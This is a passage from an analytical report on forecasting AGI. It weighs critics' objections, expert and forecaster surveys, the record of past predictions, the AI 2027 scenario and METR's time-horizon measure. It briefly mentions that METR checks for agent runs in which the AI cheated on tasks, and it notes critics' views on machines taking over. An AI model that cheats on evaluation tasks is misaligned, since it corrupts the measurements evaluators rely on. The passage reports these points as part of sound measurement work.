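| LeCun, January 2025 | Within five years, nobody sensible would use language models as the core of an AI system | Open until 2030, but they are still the core of the leading systems |
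| Marcus, January 2025 | No AGI in 2025, and agents far from reliable outside narrow uses | Largely right |
| Marcus, December 2025 | No AGI in 2026 or 2027 | Open, and dependent on the definition |
| Chollet, December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 would score under 30% on the second ARC test | Right, at about 3%, but newer models passed 80% in early 2026 |
| Chollet, 2025 | AGI in about five years, where he had earlier expected ten | Open |

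Marcus has also bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI will manage fewer than eight of ten tasks he listed by the end of 2027. One task is turning mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, which Astra has done for at least one very hard proof. Others, such as writing a Pulitzer-standard book and an Oscar-standard screenplay, will be harder to judge.

Recent progress has had the least effect on the criticism that models need far more data than people do. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, while a large language model may train on more than ten trillion, at least 100,000 times as many. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people, but he still expected human-like learners within five to 20 years.

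LeCun instead counts the data a child receives through sight. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and at two million bytes a second, the optic nerve has carried roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as the text used to train a large model. But children who are born blind also learn to speak and reason, so visual data can't fully explain how children learn. Evolution presumably explains some of the rest.

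How much a model's inefficient learning matters depends on the task. A company pays to train the model once and can then copy it, so the inefficiency may be tolerable in fields with plenty of text or checkable answers. It is a handicap where examples are scarce, such as in learning how a particular business works.

### Whether "general intelligence" means anything

In December 2025 LeCun went further and dismissed the whole idea of general intelligence, arguing that human intelligence is highly specialised. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is on or off, the number of ways to sort the possible signals into two classes is 2 raised to the power of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, and a brain could represent only a tiny fraction of them. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis seems right, and the same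 distinction defeats the intractability proof. Nearly all of those ways of sorting are noise that nobody would want to learn, and AGI as defined here has to cover only the cognitive tasks that people do.

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in 2025 that AGI is a myth that distorts public policy. He rejects the idea of an unlimited, all-purpose intelligence, the assumption that machines would develop motives of their own, and the belief that superior calculation would bring physical power. The last two objections concern whether machines could take over. Both could be correct even if a machine matched people at every kind of office work next year, so they are little help in predicting when AGI will arrive.

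Borhane Blili-Hamelin and co-authors make a more practical case in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They think the term creates an illusion of agreement among people who want different things, and that it encourages bad science because nobody can test claims about an unspecified target. They also argue that developers who promise a system for everything build up a "generality debt" by putting off decisions about what it is for and who should have a say. They would rather have researchers pursue several specific goals.

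This is sensible advice about research, and the disputes over Astra support the point about false agreement. But AGI could be a poor research goal and still be possible. Someone who finds the term useless can instead list tasks and ask when machines will do them, which is just as hard to forecast.

### Hype and the people who profit from it

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) asks who benefits from the promise of AGI. Ordinary hype soon ends in disappointment, but what the paper calls "deep hype" can attract money for years, because it places a transformation of civilisation in an undefined future, where nobody can check it. Because the goal is vague, a company that promises general intelligence can change what the term means, while a company that promises better insulin has trouble recovering if the drug fails. Belsunces Gonçalves connects deep hype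 to venture capital, which makes its money from a few enormous successes and therefore rewards grand stories.

Some of the evidence fits this argument. Brockman announced "the AGI era" and then called AGI a spiritual concept, and Goertzel gave his earliest dates in an essay written to attract investors. However, many current forecasts give dates between 2027 and 2030, soon enough that the forecasters would be embarrassed if they were wrong.

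The analysis explains why people might promote AGI whether or not it is near, so it doesn't help us determine whether it is near. Belsunces Gonçalves describes AGI as lacking technical feasibility, but he refers readers to other critics, including Fjelland and Landgrebe and Smith, for the dispute about feasibility, so that part of his case depends on theirs. The critics have financial interests too. LeCun's company is developing world models, Chollet co-founded a laboratory that is pursuing an alternative to pure scaling, and Landgrebe founded an AI firm. A financial interest is a good reason to give a person's word less weight and to look for evidence that doesn't depend on it, such as a test that outsiders can repeat, but it is not a reason to believe the opposite of what they say.

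### Which objections still stand

Recent systems have done the most to weaken claims that machines would never do a particular thing, such as hold a convincing conversation, use knowledge that nobody can state, or solve a problem unlike those in their training. The intractability proof, by contrast, failed because its logic was faulty from the start.

The doubts about learning are much better supported. No result so far shows a machine learning an unfamiliar job from a few examples and retaining what it learned, and machines' physical skills are still far behind their skill with words. These are reasons to expect a delay, but we can't infer its length from them. The doubts about reliability fall somewhere in between, since agents now complete tasks they failed in 2024 but still make mistakes that a shop assistant wouldn't.

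Some objections are untestable. If Dreyfus's followers mean that a machine without a human life would lack real understanding however well it performed, then its performance can't count against their view, and their view gives no reason to expect it to perform badly. Landgrebe's claim that machines can't master dialogue in its "full generality" is also untestable, unless he says in advance which conversation would count as mastery.

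## Surveys of experts and forecasters

Several organisations have asked AI researchers and experienced forecasters when they expect AGI, since the arguments for and against it give no firm date. The answers range over many decades, partly because the respondents disagree about AI and partly because the results depend on who was asked and how the questions were worded.

### The surveys up to 2023

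Müller and Bostrom (2016) report the best-known early survey, conducted in 2012 and 2013, in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They received 170 answers to 549 invitations, which went to people from a conference on the philosophy of AI, people from two AGI conferences in Oxford, members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most cited authors in the field. They asked when a machine would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", assuming nothing seriously disrupted science. The median dates were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%, though about one respondent in six said the chance would never reach 90%.

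The midpoint was 2040 among people from the AGI conferences and 2050 among the most cited authors. The first group gave 72 of the answers and the second only 29, which pulled the overall figure towards the earlier date. The AGI-09 survey was skewed even more towards people from AGI conferences.

AI Impacts, the research project behind Katja Grace's 2023 survey, has run a much larger series of surveys since 2016. Its main question is about unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, which it calls "high-level machine intelligence". This is a harder standard than Müller and Bostrom's because it covers every task rather than most professions and also requires machines to be cheaper. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reused almost all the questions from 2016 and surveyed researchers who had published at the same two machine learning conferences.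 In 2023 the project widened the pool to six leading conferences and journals.

| Year | Respondents | 50% date for "every task" | 50% date for "every occupation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two surveys, which is the obvious explanation for the sudden shift in the date for every task. However, the pool of respondents also widened, so the two groups aren't perfectly comparable.

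The 2023 answers about occupations were especially spread out, with a 10% chance by 2037, 79 years before the 50% date.

### Every task and every occupation

The last two columns of the table should be almost the same. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation. Yet in 2023 the date for occupations was 69 years later than the date for tasks.

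AI Impacts asked some participants about tasks (1,714 answered) and others about occupations, so no individual contradicted themselves. Because the project assigned the questions at random, the two groups should have held much the same views on average, and the gap between their answers can be attributed to the wording.

Sarma and colleagues suggest a reason when they describe the full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. But the question was when machines "could be built" to do the work, so respondents who took it literally would have ignored deployment. Some may have considered deployment anyway, because people associate the word "occupation" with licences, employers and customers.

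The order of the questions may matter more. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered particular ones, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just imagined the hardest job is likely to give a late date, whereas people asked about "every task" aren't prompted to think of a particular hard one. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has confirmed it.

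The way a question is framed has a smaller effect on forecasts, even when the event stays the same. AI Impacts asks half of the respondents for the year in which the chance of the event reaches 10%, 50% or 90%, and the other half for the chance that it happens within a given number of years. The second form tends to produce later dates. Sarma and colleagues put the effect of such framing at ten to fifteen years, about as large as the shift in forecasts between 2022 and 2023.

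The analysts' choices also affect the result. Each respondent gives only three pairs of a year and a probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts then have to fit a full curve to each respondent's answers and combine the curves. Suppose that three respondents put the chance of AGI by 2047 at 95%, 30% and 10%. The mean is 45% and the median is 30%, and a newspaper could report either as the experts' view.

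So neither "2047" nor "2116" is safe to quote as the date that AI researchers expect. Changes between surveys are more informative, because AI Impacts has kept its wording almost constant. If a bias made everyone answer twenty years too late, it would largely cancel out when we compare one survey with the next.

### Surveys since 2024

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. That forecast was out of date by the time the results came out, as OpenAI disclosed its Navier–Stokes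 proof that month.

In a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's 2025 report on the future of AI research, 76% of 475 respondents, most of them academics, thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. The question contained no date, though people often cite the result as evidence that AGI is far off. Goertzel, for example, would presumably side with the 76%, yet he expects AGI around 2029. It is also unclear what "current approaches" included. Respondents who took the phrase to mean larger models trained on more text might have answered differently about reinforcement learning and agent software, which have contributed much of the progress since.

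The Forecasting Research Institute has gone furthest in fixing a definition. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, regularly questions AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters, who have earned the name by doing unusually well in forecasting contests. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) counts 339 experts. The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives its definition of AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

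- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, judged by how people performed in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

In accountancy, for example, the system would have to outperform an accountant who is better than 90% of colleagues, on 90% of the useful desk work that accountants do. If an hour of that accountant's time costs $60, the system could spend at most $300 on the same work. It would have to do as well in law, engineering, teaching and every other mainly non-physical occupation. This standard resembles the Expert level of Morris and colleagues, with a price limit added. A system that met the performance requirements but spent $400 on that hour's work would already be AGI by the usual definition, and cheaper chips might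 soon bring it under the limit.

The institute reports a median date of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, but these dates assume that AGI comes before 2100. The panelists gave the chance of that in a separate question, and the median was 80% in both groups. Assuming AGI does come by then, experts put the chance at 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so on these figures AGI becomes more likely than not in the late 2050s. The calculation is rough, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people, but saying that experts expect AGI by 2050 somewhat overstates their answers.

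In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich complained that some questions in AI Impacts' 2023 survey told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built. Asking in two steps avoids this problem, because a sceptic on the LEAP panel can enter a low probability first and then answer the conditional question without accepting its premise.

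### Forecasting a vote

The LEAP forecasts are also predictions about opinion, because panelists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. A vote of informed people is a sensible way to settle the question, but the panel could decide that a system meeting both conditions isn't AGI, or that an impressive system that doesn't meet them is. A footnote in the institute's article adds to the risk by describing the standard as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which is higher than the 90th percentile.

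An earlier LEAP result shows how such questions can mislead. The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario for AI by 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* pointed out that the experts had instead estimated what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030. An expert who was certain that 23% of panelists would choose "rapid" would give the same answer as one who saw a 23% chance that all of them would. The institute corrected the wording in its report, according to an update in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*.

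Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts from the public, uses concrete tests instead of votes. More than a thousand people have forecast on its best-known AGI question, which requires a single system to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it as a machine, do well on exam and programming questions, and assemble a model car from the instructions. A second question, about "weak" AGI, requires a simpler Turing test, good results in school mathematics and language puzzles, and skill at an old video game. Sarma and colleagues note that estimates on such questions have moved from fifty years away to about five, counting from 2025, even where the tests include robotics.

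That would put the Metaculus date near 2030, two decades before LEAP's, but the two groups are forecasting different events. A system could assemble the car and pass the exams but be unable to do most people's jobs, and a system that did office work superbly would fail the Metaculus test if it had no robot body. Concrete tests are easy to settle, but they may not measure what people wanted to know.

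### What a median hides

A median forecast doesn't show how much the forecasters disagree. If nine forecasters all name years between 2045 and 2049, their median might be 2047. The median is also 2047 if four say 2030, one says 2047 and four say 2100. A government that planned for 2047 would roughly agree with all nine forecasters in the first case but with only one in the second.

Experts disagree more than the headline figures from surveys suggest. The 2016 AI Impacts survey published a figure of 45 years until machines could do every task, but respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected this within about 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it to take about 74. Experts were similarly divided in the LEAP survey about whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at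 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025).

The range that a survey reports with its median may not show this either. A range such as 2039 to 2065 can describe how unsure a typical expert is without including how much experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* estimates that disagreement between experts makes up about half of the total variation in their forecasts, and their individual uncertainty the rest. If the split is even, the combined spread is √2, or about 1.4, times as wide as the individual one. For the AGI question, that would widen a 26-year range to about 37 years.

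Better information may not bring experts into agreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They trace the disagreement to three issues: whether current methods can reach AGI, how quickly capability would grow, and how quickly society would change as a result. Two experts may both say 2045 when one doubts current methods and the other trusts them but expects slow adoption. A survey that collects only dates would not record this difference, even though a new result about learning would change the first expert's forecast and not the second's.

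AI Impacts concedes in its *FAQ* that when predictions vary this much, individual predictions must be fairly inaccurate on average, although the group's combined judgment could still be good. Averaging helps if people err in different directions, but it doesn't correct an error that most of them share.

### Who answers

The 2023 AI Impacts survey invited around 20,000 researchers, and 15% responded. To limit bias, the project contacted every author it could find from the six conferences and journals, described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", offered payment and sent reminders. It then compared those who replied with those who hadn't. Women were about two thirds as likely as others to take part, and people who had studied in Asia were 84% as likely. People who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than average, so a representative sample might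 have given a slightly earlier date, though nobody knows what the other 85% would have said.

Which population a survey samples can matter far more than who in that population replies. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey published by Anthropic, found that 91% of the company's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. The staff probably know more about the newest systems, and many of them do the kind of work AI is best at. But people who expect little from AI are less likely to join an AI company, and those who join acquire a stake in its success. The figures can't show how much of the gap comes from the staff's knowledge and how much from selection.

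Machine learning researchers aren't necessarily good forecasters. The AI Impacts questions cover every human task and occupation, and an expert on neural networks may know little about nursing, chip supply or labour costs. Only about 10% of the 2023 respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Superforecasters have shown skill at prediction, but mostly on events a few months or years away, and Todd found that they underestimated recent AI progress more than the AI experts did.

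### How quickly answers go stale

Opinions about AI now change faster than some surveys can be published. AI Impacts conducted its survey in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek described how reinforcement learning had improved its model's reasoning, and the results were published 21 months after the survey. The latest LEAP answers on AGI are more recent, but they also predate GPT-6 Astra.

In LEAP's eighth wave, experts predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median prediction was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model, already close to the median prediction for the end of the year. Forecasters outside the big panels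 can revise more quickly. In November 2026, for example, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

Unlike a fresh survey, a standing panel can ask the same people again. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, 264 LEAP experts and superforecasters twice rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is an 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The changes were small, and about three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer. But the changes can't come from a difference in who replied, which is always a possibility when AI Impacts compares the authors it surveyed in different years.

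### What opinion is evidence of

Surveys are good evidence about what experts believe. They show that some serious researchers expect AGI soon and others do not, although public figures often claim that none do, or that everyone who understands the technology does. AI Impacts defends its questions about risk on similar grounds, since the answers disproved the assumption that nobody working in AI was worried. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports similar concern in a newer survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

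Whether expert belief is also evidence about AGI itself depends on how the experts formed it. Sarma and colleagues think the general move towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears in surveys, on forecasting sites and in models based on computing power, which they call independent methods. These methods are only partly independent, because the researchers who answer surveys read about the same new systems as the people on Metaculus, and both groups can read the computing-power forecasts. If ChatGPT made everyone too excited, all three would have moved together. The shift shows that recent progress surprised many informed people, which is a reason to take early dates more seriously than in 2016, but treating the three sources as separate confirmations would overstate the evidence.

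Sarma and colleagues also complain that the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to tell which groups deserve more weight. A weather forecaster who says "70% chance of rain" on a hundred days can count how often it rained. Nobody can check AGI forecasts like this before AGI arrives, and even then there will be only one outcome to count. The same people's predictions about benchmarks, revenue and particular feats can be checked within a year or two, and their accuracy is a better guide to whose AGI dates to trust than the number of respondents or their job titles.

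## How past forecasts have fared

The founders of AI made the best-known forecasts of AGI, which were decades too early. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the champion in a match 39 years later. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". Boys Who Cried AI, a website that collects expired predictions, has later examples. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge said in 1993 that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and in 1996 Yudkowsky sketched a path to a singularity in 2021.

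AI research lost much of its funding because its results disappointed funders. In 1966 a committee advising the American government found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and federal agencies largely stopped funding research on it. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's science funders that AI had not had the impact its researchers had promised, and most British university groups lost their funding. The American military's research agency also cut its AI funding in the 1970s. Simon presumably hadn't expected these cuts, but his forecast would have failed even with more money, because the fastest supercomputer of 1985 performed about two billion operations a second, roughly a fifty-thousandth of Moravec's estimate for the brain.

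Famous forecasts are a poor sample of what experts believed, because people remember the embarrassing ones. When the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled dozens of computer scientists in the early 1970s, most thought human-level AI would take more than forty years.

### Ninety-five published dates

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tried to judge the record more systematically. They used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which two researchers had compiled from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, using the year the predictor gave a 50% chance, the midpoint of a range, or the median for a group of experts. If a predictor had dated only a weaker system or a superintelligence, he used that date unadjusted.

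The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common, but they also clustered. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else. They found little support for the theory that experts predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives, as only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

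The comparison between experts and others turned out to rest on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data did not classify anyone as an expert or a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column recording how each person arrived at a prediction. Its "expert authority" label covered experts who gave no reasons as well as laypeople who relied on experts. As a result, Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared on both sides of the comparison, and Goertzel counted as a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong supplied a new count for the blog version of Grace's post, AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*

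| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, though Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. The difference may not reflect knowledge, because AGI researchers, like the people at AGI-09, are self-selected. The clustering remained after the correction in every group except "others". A date about twenty years away is close enough to make the work seem important but too far off for anyone to hold the forecaster to it soon.

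Armstrong and Sotala were also troubled that the intervals given in 15 failed predictions had much the same spread as those in the rest. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because AGI had not arrived by 2012, so every prediction whose date had passed was a failure, whatever the reasoning behind it. Someone who said in 2008 that AGI was twenty years away gave the same interval as Simon but could still be right.

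Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between "grind" and "insight" has lasted better. People can estimate fairly well how long a project will take if it needs only labour and money, but not if it needs a new idea. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Mathematicians seldom tried to predict when it would be solved. If AGI needs an insight, that is a reason to widen the range of predicted dates to include both earlier and later ones.

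### Recent forecasts that were too slow

Forecasts of AI abilities have erred mostly in the other direction, but only recently. Not long after ChatGPT's release, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the 2016 AI Impacts survey's forecasts for 32 milestones with what had happened, and judged the researchers' forecasts "just right".

Forecasters in a 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored the answers of 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. AI reached it in July 2025. Across this question and three language and mathematics benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average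 chance of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Neither group was pessimistic about technology in general, since both expected green hydrogen and the capture of carbon dioxide from the air to progress far more than they did.

In October 2026 Todd scored a wider set of forecasts against the previous 18 months, including his own.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
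| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

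Todd had been more optimistic than most. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* gives a median expert forecast of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the benchmark's problems soon after the survey closed.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also misread low scores. A score that doubles every six months rises from 2% to 32% in two years, but a forecaster who sees it go from 2% to 4% and expects it to keep gaining two points every six months would predict only 10%.

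The mathematical results surprised even people who were following the benchmarks. Todd had put the chance of such a breakthrough by December 2027 at 7%, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. He credits Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, with one of the few successful forecasts. Gary Marcus had dismissed Schmidt's forecast as "pure fantasy".

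Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on 421 people who made forecasts for the end of 2025. The group already expected fast progress. Most had found the survey through an AI newsletter and its social media posts, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They were roughly right about benchmarks but still underestimated revenue. Their median forecast was almost exactly right for FrontierMath (40%, against 40.7%), too high for SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software (88%, against 80.9%), and too low for a cybersecurity test. They expected three leading companies to reach $16 billion in annualised revenue, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

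### Work and output

Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now. In 2025 he wrote that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while".

The standard example of the opposite mistake comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. But the number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, according to *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the website AI Forecast Ledger. Anyone who had used AI test scores to forecast layoffs would have made a similar error in 2025, even if they had the scores right.

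### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might automate programming in early 2027 and lead to superintelligence by the end of that year. Most forecasts consist of a date or a number, but this one contains many intermediate predictions that its authors can check. They express the result as a pace, where 100% means events are on schedule and 50% means they are taking twice as long.

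*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's first check of its AI 2027 scenario, estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year instead of the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation was well behind, reaching $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June. The top score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%.

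Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90% by August 2026. At 75%, AI would be able to replace a leading company's programmers by mid-2027. Some of the rise may be because they dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the slow SWE-bench result. They also admit that some predictions were clearly wrong. As far as they could tell, China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort, and public concern about AI had barely changed in the survey they used to measure it.

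Even a careful check like this depends on judgment. In February, the pace was about 58% to 66% when averaged over categories of prediction, but 75% when averaged over individual predictions, because nearly half of those concerned computing power. For the length of programming task that AI could complete, the pace was 104% when measured against a typical run of the authors' forecasting model, but 66% against their originally published graph, which contained an error. The speed-up that AI gives to research is harder still to score because nobody can observe it directly. Its score fell mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of the initial speed-up.

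Still, this is a good record for a scenario that many readers thought absurdly fast. So far the record covers only the easier part, before AI automates programming. The scenario's boldest claims are about what happens after that, and the pace of progress beforehand doesn't show whether it would then accelerate as predicted.

### Promises from company leaders

Todd found that company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, though only slightly. He suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, it tended to happen in six to 18 months.

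In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, as Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026) recounts. AI Forecast Ledger marks this forecast as a miss. A review on the forum LessWrong, *2025 in AI predictions*, called it "probably wrong" but said the true share might still be pretty high. The forecast is hard to settle because the share depends heavily on whose code one counts. AI Forecast Ledger also records a miss for Sam Altman, who had expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

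Forecasts of AGI itself have done worse. Asked in May 2024 how long AGI would take, Elon Musk answered "Next year". Late that year he expected AI to surpass any single human by the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. A reader of Todd's 2025 article *The case for AGI by 2030* complained that Amodei had described something much like AGI as two to three years away in 2023, and that it still seemed two to three years away 20 months later. It is too early to judge Amodei's forecast that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything "by 2026 or 2027", or Altman's that AGI would probably arrive before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

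These leaders can see unreleased models, which helps them predict the next year's abilities. They also need to impress investors and recruits. It seems sensible to take their specific near-term predictions seriously but add some months to the dates. A predicted date for AGI that gets later every year deserves little weight.

### What a track record can settle

We can already score benchmark forecasts, but so far their accuracy has been little help in choosing between forecasts of when AGI will arrive. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-range questions and their views about long-range risks. Epoch AI likewise found that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as people who expected them later. Two forecasters can agree on next year's score but disagree about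 how much it matters. In the August forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, for example, all three authors had the same evidence, but Kokotajlo's median date for automated programming was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030.

The verdict also depends on which forecasts the scorer counts. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five predictions, only one of which had come true, which suggests that people expect too much of AI. Todd covered much of the same period and concluded the opposite. Both can be right, because the website collects the loudest public claims, while most of Todd's forecasts came from surveys and panels. The verdict depends on the grading standard too. Hinton predicted that software would outperform radiologists, but the website graded him on how many radiologists had jobs. His advice to stop training radiologists was clearly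 bad, but the number employed doesn't show whether software reads scans better than they do.

Todd's examples are also less independent than they appear. Benchmark scores, revenue and mathematical discoveries all rose because the same few models improved faster than people had expected. Ten forecasts that missed for this reason are closer to one large surprise than to ten separate ones. If progress had returned to its earlier trend in 2025, many of the same forecasters would have looked too optimistic.

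In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend, which is a reason to start from the trend, at least for quantities that people already measure. Todd says he had adopted the faster trend by the end of 2025, and the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. Since they have already updated, moving their current dates even earlier because the old ones were too late would correct for the same error twice.

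## Tests of AI systems against people

When forecasters extend a trend in AI ability, they most often use the time horizon, a measure introduced in March 2025 by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. Ordinary benchmarks make poor trend lines because models soon get nearly everything right. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how this happened with MMLU, an exam with subjects from history to astronomy. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and they can't go much higher because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Another problem is that nobody can say how much harder one exam is than another. METR addressed both problems by measuring a task's difficulty by the time a person needs to do it.

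### Timing people, then machines

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. METR's staff collect self-contained tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person a few seconds, and the hardest about 30 hours.
2. They pay skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as possible, with the same instructions the AI will get. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task.
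3. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and the staff check for runs in which it cheated.
4. They fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
5. They find the length at which the curve crosses 50%, which is the agent's 50% time horizon.

The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the agent works on it. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete.

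Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's curve as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

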